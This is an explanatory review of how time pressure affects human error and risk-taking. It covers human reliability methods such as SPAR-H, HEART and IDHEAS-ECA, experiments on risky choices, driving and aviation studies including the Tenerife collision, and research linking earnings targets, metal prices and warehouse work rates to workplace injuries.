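| 40 | 0.003% | 0.17% |

With 25 minutes available, the choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution hardly matters. With 40, the normal distribution gives about one overrun in 30,000 attempts, and the lognormal gives one in 600. Using the wrong distribution therefore distorts the estimate most for tasks that seem to have plenty of time.

The time available may also be uncertain, for instance when nobody knows exactly how fast a tank will drain. If it averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of an overrun rises from 2% to 8% under normal distributions. In an NRC example with a typical 20 minutes needed and 30 available, Pt was 0.013% when the analyst treated the 30 minutes as exact. It was 0.29% with a lognormal distribution for the time available and 2.5% with a Weibull, another common distribution. The highest estimate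 is nearly 200 times the lowest, even though the typical times are the same.

Time pressure counts towards Pc. A feeling of urgency doubles the base probability of failing to notice or understand something and triples the probability of carrying out an action wrongly, but for decisions it raises the probability of error by only 15%. If rushing makes people stop checking their own work, the weight is 10 for noticing and for acting, close to HEART's 11.

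These weights are added together, whereas HEART and SPAR-H multiply theirs. Weights of 3 and 10 make an error 1 + (3 − 1) + (10 − 1) = 12 times as likely, compared with 30 times if they were multiplied. The NRC acknowledges that simple addition may not describe factors that affect one another, and lists this for further work.

### Where the numbers came from

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces SPAR-H's time multipliers to a table in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. The table gives the chance that control room staff will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a certain time. It is 0.1 at 20 minutes, 0.01 at 30 minutes, 0.001 at an hour and 0.0001 at a day. SPAR-H uses the 30-minute figure as its base, following a rule of thumb that operators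 should have half an hour before they must act. At 20 minutes, two-thirds of that time, the probability is ten times the base.

This origin helps explain a conflict between SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA. Suppose the task that takes 20 minutes on average is a diagnosis, and the crew has two-thirds of that time, a little over 13 minutes. SPAR-H gives a 10% chance of failure, while the bell curve in IDHEAS-ECA gives a 91% chance of running out of time. Part of the gap arises because IDHEAS-ECA assumes a normal pace, whereas a real crew would speed up. Another part arises because SPAR-H treats the ratio between two THERP deadlines, 20 and 30 minutes after an event, as a ratio between the time allowed and the time the work takes. Those deadlines do not show how long the crew needed, since a crew can have 30 minutes for a diagnosis that usually takes ten.

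THERP's table also has a probability of 0.5 at 10 minutes, which SPAR-H leaves out. Laumann and Rasmussen found no explanation for the omission and argued that 10 minutes might fit "barely adequate time" better than 20. They proposed a multiplier of 50 for extreme time pressure, kept 10 for moderate or high pressure, and called the 0.01 multiplier for ample time very optimistic. They offered these changes for discussion while adapting SPAR-H for the oil industry, and they too wanted experts to set the new figures.

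Laumann and Rasmussen also found that analysts may count time pressure twice. SPAR-H's main guide treats time pressure as part of stress, while another guide says that available time can include feeling rushed. An analyst might therefore multiply the error rate by 10 for short time and again by 2 for the stress it causes. In an earlier study by Boring, which Laumann and Rasmussen cite, analysts' ratings of time and stress had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. Tight deadlines are stressful, so some correlation is natural, but the overlapping definitions make it hard to know how much of it is double counting.

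For HEART, Bell and Williams screened some 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments that tested an error-producing condition, had at least ten people in each group, used participants who resembled the working population and reported usable data on errors. They excluded studies that measured only reaction times. Only 180 papers met the standard, which would be about five for each of the 38 conditions if spread evenly.

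Bell and Williams judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, including time pressure. This is weaker support than it seems, because they passed a condition if they found either new evidence for it or nothing to challenge the old figure. They repeat the figure of about 11 without showing the studies behind it. They also explain that they set multipliers by looking at how the results clustered and estimating the worst case, using expert judgement to deal with outliers. The figure of 11 is therefore an upper limit, not the usual effect of a deadline.

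Some of their revisions rest on little evidence. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies whose effects ranged from 1.02 to 2.2. They found one new study on having more people in a team than the job needs, and in it learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail a test with another learner in the car. Williams also had an interest in the outcome, since he had created HEART and his firm paid for part of the review, alongside Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Bell and Williams acknowledge that the size of many effects remains uncertain.

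### How well the methods have been tested

Bell and Williams report that several validation studies found HEART's estimates broadly correlated with known data. A correlation means that the method tends to rank tasks in the right order, which helps a manager decide what to fix first. The probabilities themselves could still be wrong, because estimates that were all a tenth of the true values would correlate perfectly with them.

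Researchers have also compared the predictions of several methods with how real crews performed in control room simulators. The NRC concluded from two such projects that, whatever the method, analysts often reached different answers because they had described the situation differently before doing any calculation. They may have disagreed about which steps were essential, or what the crew would see on its instruments. A more accurate multiplier for time would not remove that disagreement.

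Simulators are also a poor way to check very small probabilities. To be 95% confident that a crew fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would have to watch about 3,000 attempts and see no failures. They can more easily test estimates for hard tasks under severe time limits, because failures are common.

Laboratory results offer a rough check on the multipliers. The radiologists who read scans at double speed missed something major 2.7 times as often, fairly close to the weight of 2 that IDHEAS-ECA assigns to urgency when people have to notice things. People judging moving dots made five times as many errors when told to be quick. Both results are below HEART's maximum of 11, but neither group was doing the kind of work that engineers normally use these methods to assess.

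IDHEAS-ECA has been tested less than its detail might suggest. In 2019 six analysts used its software to calculate error probabilities for emergency equipment at nuclear plants, but they skipped the early steps in which an analyst works out what the task involves. The NRC describes the exercise as "neither verification nor validation" of the method. In 2021 six analysts applied the method to six examples while developing guidance on how one error affects the next. Working through examples can show that a method is usable, but checking its accuracy requires comparing its estimates with observed failures.

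### What recent work for regulators has changed

The most important change since SPAR-H is that the NRC has begun to record the evidence for each number. Xing and colleagues write that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. In response, they sorted human error data from plants, simulators, other industries and experiments into 27 tables, one of which covers time pressure and stress. For IDHEAS-ECA, NRC staff gave the most credit to data collected systematically from plant operations and the least to laboratory experiments with students.

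Where data are missing, the weights often still depend on judgement. When staff had evidence that a factor mattered but no error rates, they assigned it a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 until better data were available. In 2021, three experts estimated the weights for poor prioritising and scheduling of work. They settled on 50 for understanding a situation and for making decisions, and 10 for noticing things and carrying out actions. These are among the largest weights in IDHEAS-ECA, and managers control how work is prioritised and scheduled. The NRC tells analysts who use these weights to record the uncertainty in them.

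The NRC has also funded work on the time estimates. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted several distributions to operators' times in older simulator experiments, and the lognormal fitted best. The laboratory based its estimate of how widely crews vary on control rooms, so the NRC warns that the estimate may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in a plant.

The laboratory then asked experts how to estimate the time a task needs and the time available. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with four specialists from the NRC and two from industry. The workshop followed formal rules for reducing bias, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, but lacked the resources for the recommended independent review during the process. It collected advice about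 methods and produced no new probabilities, so it left the multipliers unchanged.

### Why a control room multiplier does not fit research

Bell and Williams argue that HEART can be applied confidently in many settings because each multiplier draws on a wide range of studies. The NRC also considers IDHEAS-ECA feasible to use outside the nuclear industry. Extending the methods this way is reasonable for work that resembles operating a plant, such as setting up a radiotherapy machine or replacing a brake unit. These tasks have known steps and a clear standard of success, and people have done them often enough for an analyst to estimate how long they take.

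Research has few of these features. Suppose a team has six weeks to find out whether a new battery can catch fire in ways nobody has thought of. An analyst has no nominal probability to multiply, because nobody knows how many dangers there are to find. The analyst also can't easily estimate the time needed, because the team can always run another test. If the deadline is two weeks earlier, the team will probably still deliver a report on time but test fewer batteries or ask a narrower question. Neither Pt nor a count of mistakes would measure that loss.

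Feedback also differs. An operator who opens the wrong valve may see a pressure reading change or hear an alarm, and IDHEAS-ECA's base figures already assume that people check their own work or one another's. A researcher who never thinks of the dangerous test gets no such feedback.

Even when researchers know how often they make a certain error, the multiplier may not apply. If a team normally misses 10% of the faults in a design, multiplying that rate by 11 would mean missing 110% of them, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by 11 instead would give 55%, but there is no evidence that 11 is the right multiplier for odds.

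The drift diffusion model shows why a single multiplier is unlikely to exist. In the earlier example, halving the boundary made errors 19 times as common for a very careful mechanic, but less than twice as common for one who was already hasty. Control room crews follow well-tested procedures and make few errors, so their error rate can rise by a large factor when they hurry. People exploring a new problem are wrong much more often at any pace, so their error rate can't rise by as large a factor.

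An organisation that wants figures for its own research could plant known faults in a design, give some teams four weeks to find them and others six, and count what each team finds. This would measure how a shorter deadline affects the discovery of faults that somebody already knew how to plant. A shorter deadline could cause teams to miss even more of the unfamiliar faults.

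## How time pressure changes the risks people accept

A human error probability applies to people who are trying to do a task correctly, but people in a hurry may also knowingly do something more dangerous because it is quicker. For example, a driver who is late for work and pulls out into a shorter gap in the traffic than usual may have chosen to take the extra risk rather than made an error.

### Accepting the danger, choosing less consistently or missing it

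Three things could explain why the driver pulled out into a short gap. The driver may have judged the gap correctly and decided that arriving on time was worth the extra danger. The driver may have kept the usual standards but applied them less consistently, and so accepted a gap that would normally have seemed too short. Or the driver may have failed to see a motorcycle in the far lane. A witness would see the same manoeuvre in all three cases, but an employer who stopped penalising lateness would directly change the driver's reasons for pulling out only in the first case.

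Time pressure can make people look more willing to take risks when they are only choosing less consistently. Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, describe people who choose the riskier of two similar gambles 40% of the time when unhurried and 45% when hurried. These people may have become less averse to risk, or they may have made more mistakes, which would move the rate toward the 50% expected from random choice.

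Olschewski and Rieskamp use a model with one number for each explanation. A person's attitude to risk is β, which is negative for someone who dislikes it, and the noise in their choices is θ:

- value of an option = average payoff + β × standard deviation of the payoff
- chance of choosing the gamble = Φ[(value of the gamble − value of the sure sum) / θ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a 50% chance and a large positive difference into a chance close to 100%.

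Suppose a person must choose between €50 for certain and a coin toss that pays €110 or nothing. The toss pays €55 on average, with a standard deviation of €55. A person with a β of −0.2 subtracts €11 for the risk and values the toss at €44, €6 less than the sure sum. With a θ of 24, this person picks the toss 40% of the time. If time pressure doubles θ to 48, that rises to 45%, although the person's dislike of risk hasn't changed. A real change in attitude, with β rising from −0.2 to −0.145 and no extra noise, would also give 45%.

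A researcher can separate the two by adding a choice in which the person usually prefers the toss, for instance by cutting the sure sum to €38.

| | Picks the toss over €50 | Picks the toss over €38 |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 40% | 60% |
| Hurried, noisier choices | 45% | 55% |
| Hurried, less averse to risk | 45% | 65% |

Random choices move both figures towards 50%, while a greater willingness to take risks raises both. If an experiment offered only the €50 choice, researchers could not tell these two effects apart. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis about mental ability rather than time pressure, warns that most risk-taking tasks often misclassify random choices as risk-seeking.

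A hurried person may also overlook part of the gamble. Someone who compares only the best outcomes, €110 and €50, will always take the toss, while someone who compares only the worst, nothing and €50, will never take it. Both ignore the odds, so a simpler way of choosing can make people look either bolder or more cautious.

### Experiments with money

Olschewski and Rieskamp had 43 current and former students make 240 choices between gambles, half within two seconds and half within 30. They chose the two-second limit because people in a pretest typically took 1.8 seconds just to say which of two fixed sums was larger. In this experiment and a second one, people took the riskier gamble more often under time pressure. Based on modelling, the researchers attributed this mainly to noise, with choices becoming less consistent, as expected from the drift diffusion model. Attitudes to risk did not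 change systematically, though slightly more people used simple rules under time pressure.

Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, also found more risk-taking. Their 38 students chose between a box marked 10 and a box marked 50, then won or lost that many jiao, a small unit of Chinese money. Wins and losses were equally likely, so the 50 box offered larger swings but no better average return. The students chose it more often as the time limit fell from three seconds to two, and then to one. Lin and Jia compared the shares of risky choices without estimating noise separately, so the result could reflect either explanation. They also recorded an electrical response in the brain that follows feedback and is usually stronger after losses. It was weakest under the one-second limit, which may mean that hurried students took in the results less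 fully.

The effect of hurry may also depend on whether people stand to gain or lose. According to prospect theory, an influential account of choice under risk, people tend to avoid gambles when they could gain and accept them when they could lose. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, expected hurry to strengthen both tendencies. In four experiments, about 1,700 people chose between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger sum or nothing. Other choices had the same form but involved losses. Some people had to answer within seven seconds, and others had to wait seven or 20 seconds first. The table gives the share of choices in which people gambled.

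| Experiment | Gains, forced wait | Gains, 7-second limit | Losses, forced wait | Losses, 7-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 73% | 65% | 35% | 43% |
| United States | 79% | 69% | 54% | 63% |
| Austria, first | 52% | 45% | 44% | 53% |
| Austria, second | 59% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

People with the seven-second limit gambled more over losses in all four experiments and less over gains in three of them. Kirchler and colleagues found that these people's choices were also noisier, but noise probably doesn't fully explain the differences. In the American experiment, gambling over losses rose from 54% to 63%. If everyone's choices had become noisier to a similar degree, it would have moved towards 50%.

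However, the forced wait, rather than the hurry, probably changed how people treated losses. The second Austrian experiment included a group of 202 people who could answer whenever they liked. They gambled over losses 45% of the time, the same as people given seven seconds, while those who had to wait did so 40% of the time. For gains, the group with no limit gambled 64% of the time, more than either other group, and Kirchler and colleagues consider that result inconclusive.

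*Tempus fugit* reports two experiments in which time pressure made people take fewer risks when facing losses but had no effect when they faced gains. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, people became more averse to losing and keener to win, depending on how the choice was presented. One possible reason is that people in a hurry concentrate on their chance of at least breaking even. Kirchler and colleagues note that the experiments were fairly small, with 176 and 95 people, used a four-second limit, and did not separate random error in people's choices from their attitudes to risk.

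Strict limits also create a selection problem, because some people do not answer in time. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* reports that people differ considerably in how well they cope with time pressure, so those who meet a limit are not a random sample of those who started. In Kirchler's hurried groups, people left between 2.5% and 6.2% of choices unanswered. Those omissions are probably too few to explain the main results, but a tighter limit could exclude many more.

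The largest review, *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024), combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people, but does not settle whether time pressure makes people take more or fewer risks. According to the abstract, time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. A summary in Consumer Researcher, published under the same title, reverses the two percentages. The journal abstract is the better authority, but neither version supports a simple rule that hurry makes people bolder. The percentages also reflect only the direction of each effect, not its size.

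Belli and colleagues found that the effect of time pressure on risk-taking depended on how the experiment was designed. Time pressure led to less risk-taking when outcomes were framed as losses rather than gains, and when people read the odds instead of learning them by trial and error. Experiments that compared pressure with no pressure showed more risk-taking than those that compared high pressure with low. According to Consumer Researcher, the effect of framing also varied by culture. Time pressure reduced risk-taking over losses in countries such as the United States but increased it in countries such as India. Kirchler's American experiment suggested the opposite for the United States, though its comparison group had to wait.

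### Drivers and motorcyclists

In these experiments with gambles, choosing the risky option saved no time. On the road and in a workshop, people often take risks to save time. A late driver may therefore accept more danger because each minute matters more, even if their attitude to risk has not changed. The experiments leave out this reason for taking risks, so their mixed results are weak evidence that hurry is harmless in physical work.

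Pawar and Velaga (2022), in *Analyzing the impact of time pressure on drivers' safety*, tested 94 drivers in a driving simulator in Bombay. Under no, low and high time pressure, each driver had to choose when to cross or join traffic at junctions without signals, a decision researchers call gap acceptance. Drivers accepted shorter gaps in traffic when hurried. Compared with no time pressure, the estimated probability of an accident was 127% higher under low time pressure and 181% higher under high time pressure.

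These are relative increases, so a crash was 2.27 and 2.81 times as likely as without time pressure. If a driver had a 1% chance of crashing in the simulator when unhurried, that chance would rise to about 2.3% and 2.8%. About 70% of the total increase appeared under low pressure. In the same study, drivers who had slept at least eight hours had a 54.7% lower accident risk. That is about as large as the difference between low pressure and none, although people who sleep that long may also differ in other ways.

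The drivers may have accepted shorter gaps because their judgement became less consistent, rather than because they became more willing to take risks. A driver who wrongly rejects a safe gap can wait for another, but cannot undo pulling out into a short one. Less consistent judgement would therefore make accepted gaps shorter on average, even if drivers were as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

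Drivers' choices at a yellow light give somewhat better evidence of deliberate risk-taking, because the signal is easy to see and a driver who speeds up to beat it has probably noticed it. Pawar, Velaga and Mishra (2022), in *Impact of time pressure on acceleration behavior and crossing decision*, found that the likelihood of crossing rose 2.73 times under low time pressure and 4.26 times under high. High pressure also raised by 77% the odds that drivers would accelerate all the way to the junction instead of slowing down all the way.

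In *Predicting Time Pressure of Powered Two-Wheeler Riders for Proactive Safety Interventions*, Shevtekar, Maurya and Sil (2026) studied motorcyclists, who have little protection in a crash. They asked 51 experienced male riders in India to imagine travelling to an examination. Each rode a 4.8 km simulated route three times, first with ample time and then, in separate rides, with 90% and 80% of that time. On the 80% ride, they also heard warnings, for example that the gate might close.

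| | Ample time | 80% of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 33.1 | 49.0 |
| Turns at the wrong speed, per ride | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Sudden braking, per ride | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| Turns without signalling, per ride | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Serious violations, per ride | 5.73 | 6.31 |

Covering the same distance in 80% of the time requires going 25% faster on average, but these riders went 48% faster. If the limits were about 80% of their actual unhurried times, they sped up by almost twice as much as they needed to. The warnings about the gate may have contributed to this, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the time limit.

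Hurried riders committed only 10% more violations per ride, a small increase given how widely riders differed. But at the average speeds, a rider covers 4.8 km in about 8.7 minutes when unhurried and 5.9 minutes when hurried, so violations per minute rose by about 63%. Here too, the result depends on whether violations are counted by time or by job.

Shevtekar, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *MotoSafety*, report on the same 51 riders, so their paper adds detail but not independent support. Under high time pressure, the riders followed other vehicles 14% more closely and made 27% more dangerous overtaking moves. They were young and middle-aged men with no real examination to miss, so the results may not hold for a courier who loses pay for arriving late.

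Time pressure can make riders less likely to take some kinds of risk. Gupta, Pawar and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling distraction tendency of motorized two-wheeler drivers in time pressure situations*, found that it reduced the odds of distraction from phone calls by 48%, from texting by 33% and from talking to a passenger by 77%. Using a phone is dangerous but doesn't save time, unlike speeding or turning into a short gap. A manager trying to predict which rules hurried staff will break could therefore start by listing the ones that slow them down.

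### What pilots reported about hurrying

Pilots' incident reports offer evidence from real work. For *'Hurry-up' Syndrome Identified as a Causal Factor In Aviation Safety Incidents*, McElhatton and Drew (1993) searched the full reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System for words such as "hurry", "rush" and "late". They found 1,142 reports, about 3% of the total, and selected 125 relevant ones involving airline and commuter flights with at least two pilots.

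The error began before the aircraft left the gate in 63% of the reports, and while it was taxiing out in another 27%. The consequences often came later, and 33% of the incidents occurred during take-off. McElhatton and Drew attribute these early errors to the way work at the gate differs from work in flight, where one required step usually leads to the next. Before departure, pilots may have to deal with fuel, weather, paperwork and a late repair at about the same time, in no set order and sometimes in different places, so they can easily miss something without noticing.

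Sixty percent of the errors involved doing a task wrongly or doing an unnecessary one. McElhatton and Drew put errors of omission at 38%, but the count printed beside that figure is 24 out of 128, which is 19%. Distraction played a part in 47% of the reports. Where McElhatton and Drew assigned responsibility, they attributed the error to the whole crew in 69% of cases. Two pilots in the same hurry may therefore be less likely to catch each other's errors than they seem.

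Deviations from an air traffic control clearance or federal rules were the most common result, appearing in 60 reports. These deviations were not necessarily deliberate, because a pilot can leave a cleared altitude by mistake. Many of the errors came from forgetting or overlooking something, and the crew may not have known they were taking a risk.

Pilots were rarely ordered to hurry, so an airline that looked only for managers rushing crews would have missed nearly all of the pressure. Pressure from supervisors appeared in one report, pressure from gate agents and ground staff, who had their own schedules to meet, in 31, and the pilots' own predisposition to hurry in 80.

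Like accident records, these reports cannot show how often hurrying leads to an incident, because they leave out the rushed departures on which nothing went wrong. The 3% figure means little unless we know how often crews are rushed. If hurry contributed to 3% of incidents, rushed flights would be about three times as likely as others to have one if crews were rushed on 1% of all flights, but no more likely if crews were rushed on 3%. The share of errors that began at the gate has the same limitation, since crews may also hurry most there.

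### Plan continuation and the Tenerife collision

Plan continuation is the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed so much that someone starting afresh would choose differently. A pilot may continue towards an airport as the weather gets worse, or a maintenance crew may keep to the planned departure time after finding a seized bolt. Conditions often change in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to force a new decision. Stopping also has an obvious drawback, while carrying on will probably turn out well. Time pressure can make that drawback worse and leave people less attention for signs that the plan no longer fits. If nothing goes wrong, people have some reason to do the same next time, and organisations can come to accept more risk in a similar way.

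A common example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two Boeing 747s collided in fog at Tenerife in the Canary Islands in March 1977. A KLM aircraft was taking off while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing on the same runway. The collision killed 583 people, and 61 survived.

McElhatton and Drew draw on an 18-month investigation by the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. The KLM crew wanted to return to Amsterdam that evening without exceeding the legal limits on their working hours, and they worried that the weather would delay them. The captain said on the cockpit recording, "Hurry, or else it [the weather] will close again completely." The Pan Am crew also worried about the weather, and they had already lost more than an hour because the KLM aircraft and its fuel trucks were blocking the taxiway.

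The KLM crew planned to leave before the fog closed in and their duty hours ran out. That was reasonable as long as they could be sure the runway was clear. By the time they were ready to go, they could not see the Pan Am aircraft and relied on radio messages to locate it. The captain began the take-off without clearance. As the aircraft gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was off the runway. The captain said it was and continued. Checking with the tower would have meant abandoning the take-off and perhaps spending the night in Tenerife.

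The captain seems to have believed that the runway was clear, so he almost certainly did not knowingly risk hitting another aircraft. Hurry probably affected what he checked more than how much danger he was willing to accept. McElhatton and Drew allow for both effects, writing that time pressure contributed to the crews' disregard of hazards or their failure to recognise them. Part of the pressure came from a safety measure, the limits on working hours meant to keep tired pilots from flying.

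The causes that McElhatton and Drew list from the accident investigation do not include hurry. The investigation cited the KLM pilot for not following approved procedures and not abandoning the take-off, and it also named misunderstood orders and instructions, low cloud and fog. The effect of hurry is especially hard to isolate because the fog gave both crews a reason to rush and hid the aircraft from each other. Even a hurried KLM crew would probably have seen the other aircraft in time in clear weather, and a crew with no deadline could still have misunderstood a radio message and taken off into the fog.

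## Quotas, piece rates and earnings targets: effects on injuries and reporting

A deadline sets when people must finish, while a target sets how much they must produce. The brake crew with forty minutes gains nothing by finishing in thirty. If the airline paid a piece rate for each brake unit fitted, the crew could earn more by working faster throughout the shift. With a quota of four units a shift, the crew would have a strong reason to hurry when it was about to fall one short, but none after fitting the fourth. Piece rates and quotas both count the units fitted, so they give the crew a reason to take time away from uncounted work such as checking.

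### Dividing an hour between output and checking

Economists analyse this problem with the multitask model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. A worker divides limited time among several tasks, and the employer can measure some tasks better than others. A larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, even if the worker is neither lazy nor careless.

Suppose a mechanic rebuilds brake units in a workshop for €5 each. A unit takes ten minutes to assemble and five to check. It has a 1% chance of leaving with a fault if the mechanic checks it and a 10% chance otherwise. The mechanic could divide an hour in these ways:

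| | Units | Pay | Expected faults | Faults per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every unit | 4 | €20 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Check two units of five | 5 | €25 | 0.32 | 6.4 |
| Check none | 6 | €30 | 0.60 | 10 |

Skipping every check raises the mechanic's pay by half and makes faults ten times as common per unit.

The mechanic may also care about faults, out of pride or for fear of blame. If p is the pay per unit and k is the amount the mechanic would give up to avoid one fault, then:

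- value of an hour = p × units − k × expected faults

Let k be how much a mechanic minds a fault, in euros. Checking every unit is then worth 20 − 0.04k to the mechanic, and checking none is worth 30 − 0.6k. The two are equal when k is about €18, so mechanics with a higher k will check every unit and those with a lower k will check none. If the employer doubles the pay per unit, the threshold rises to about €36, and mechanics whose k falls between the two thresholds will stop checking.

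The employer could also pay for checks. Five minutes of assembly earns €2.50, so a check would have to earn at least that much. But a manager can see a signature more easily than a check, and paying for signatures rewards mechanics who sign without looking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an employer cannot measure an important task, a fixed wage may work better than any bonus. Their argument assumes that people will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay and that the tasks compete for the same time. If the mechanic had to repair faulty units later without pay, the piece rate would reward some checking.

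### Companies that just reach a profit forecast

Large companies also have targets in the form of stock market analysts' forecasts of earnings per share, and investors can react badly to a small shortfall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. Managers who expect to fall slightly short can ask staff to produce more, or cut spending on areas such as training and supervision.

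In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether injuries rise when managers try to meet earnings forecasts. They used more than 35,000 yearly injury records from individual American workplaces, covering 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They compared companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents with companies that missed it or beat it by more. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the first group, after adjustment for other differences. In a blog post, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12%.

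The median workplace in the companies that just reached their forecasts had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in the others. In a factory of 500 people, that difference would mean nearly three more injuries a year.

The pattern makes two other explanations less likely. Injuries were not highest at the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably, as they should have been if busy years raised both profits and injuries. Nor were they highest at the companies that missed, as they should have been if bad management caused both injuries and poor profits. The results also fit the steps managers took to reach the forecast better than they fit pressure alone, because a company that missed by one cent had presumably been under as much pressure as one that beat its forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel could not observe those steps directly, and they describe their results as consistent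 with managers and employees overlooking safety.

Harder work seems to explain only a little of the 12% gap in injuries between companies that just reached their earnings forecasts and other companies. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries at the companies that just reached their forecasts, relative to the others. At that rate, output per employee would have to more than double to account for the gap. Injuries also rose where companies cut discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel had to use this much broader category because companies do not publish what they spend on safety.

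The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries increased insurance costs by more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This fits the multitask model, because each of these conditions gives managers more to lose from an injury, just as a higher k gives the mechanic more to lose from a fault.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. Managers at those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may improve safety by asking about it, even though their earnings forecasts give managers a reason to neglect it.

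Removing earnings forecasts might also improve safety. The UCLA Anderson Review describes 2020 research that found safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took listed companies private. But the new owners changed more than the forecasts, and they also wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

### Mines when the price of metal rises

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test of cause, using short-term changes in world metal prices as a natural experiment. No American mine is large enough to set the price of gold or copper. When the price rises, an hour spent on safety training costs a mine more in lost sales, but the mine also has more money for safer equipment, so injuries could in theory rise or fall.

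Charles and colleagues matched quarterly prices for 16 metals with the injury records of American mines from 1983 to 2015. After a 1% rise in price, a mine's total injuries rose by 0.14% in the next quarter, and its injuries per hour worked rose by 0.15%. By that estimate, a 50% rise in price would increase the injury rate by about 6%.

The evidence for a rise in injuries per hour is weaker than the evidence for a rise in total injuries. Charles and colleagues found that total injuries rose by 0.14% and hours worked by 0.33%, which implies that injuries per hour fell by about 0.2%. The mismatch with the increase per hour they reported probably comes from how they handled zeros. A percentage change from zero can't be calculated, so they first added a small amount to each injury and hours figure, and the results depend partly on the amounts added. They repeated the analysis of total injuries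 with a method that needs no such adjustment and got nearly the same answer.

Other results suggest that mines became less careful as well as busier. At routine inspections, which the law requires whether or not a mine has had an accident, inspectors found 0.13% more safety and health violations for each 1% rise in price. Violations that inspectors attributed to serious negligence also increased, although the paper gives the figure as 0.05% in one place and 6% in another, and the larger is probably a misprint. Injuries from falls and machinery rose along with those from overexertion, so long hours probably don't explain the whole increase.

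New workers account for part of the increase. Injuries rose among both newer and longer-serving workers, but the rise was about three times as large among those with less than six months at a mine. Future prices were unrelated to current injuries, as one would expect if the price changes caused the increase rather than reflecting a longer trend.

Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of having more money from the effect of having more valuable output by looking at companies whose mines produce different metals. If the price of silver rises, the owner of a silver mine and a gold mine has more to spend on both, but an hour's work in the gold mine is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the price of metals from a company's other mines reduced a mine's injury rate by 0.021%. Extra money seems to have made mines slightly safer, while the chance to earn more from each hour of production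 made them more dangerous.

The pressure probably came through managers more than through miners' own pay. Piece rates were rare in the industry, and Charles and colleagues found no sign that bonuses varied with metal prices.

In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state gave managers more reason to fear an accident. In the second year after the disaster, productivity was 11% lower and accident rates were between 18% and 80% lower. The lost output cost about two and a half times the estimated value of the safety gained. The range for accidents is too wide to calculate precisely how much output mines lost for each accident avoided, but the fall in output suggests that work on safety took time that mines would otherwise have spent producing.

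### Work rates in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon can measure each worker's output hour by hour. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes how the company counts the items people pick, pack or store and records the time they spend not working. Workers told the committee that they gained nothing by meeting the required rate but faced warnings and eventually dismissal for missing it. To keep up, some regularly committed what HSE calls situational violations, such as using a ladder improperly or lifting something heavy without asking a colleague for help.

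In some jobs, Amazon's system sent automatic warnings to the slowest 5% of workers. If everyone works faster to avoid a warning, the pace needed to avoid one also rises. In late 2020, warnings went only to workers who were also below half the expected rate, which may have limited this effect. Amazon calls its expectations reasonable because it bases them on what the team at each site is already achieving.

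The most detailed evidence on pace comes from an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria. Injuries at the company's warehouses fell by 40% from 2019 levels early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and Amazon wanted to know why. The project team analysed the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, using 42 variables that included staffing, customer demand, the weights people lifted and past injuries. In the documents that the Senate HELP Committee obtained, the team reported that:

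- injury risk rose with the number of items a worker handled per hour;
- at some sites, a worker's risk doubled after a first warning about speed;
- each extra 15 hours of flexible time off went with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

During the period studied, Amazon had paused its automatic warnings and, for about two months, allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team proposed continuing the pause and giving workers more time off. Senior managers refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work.

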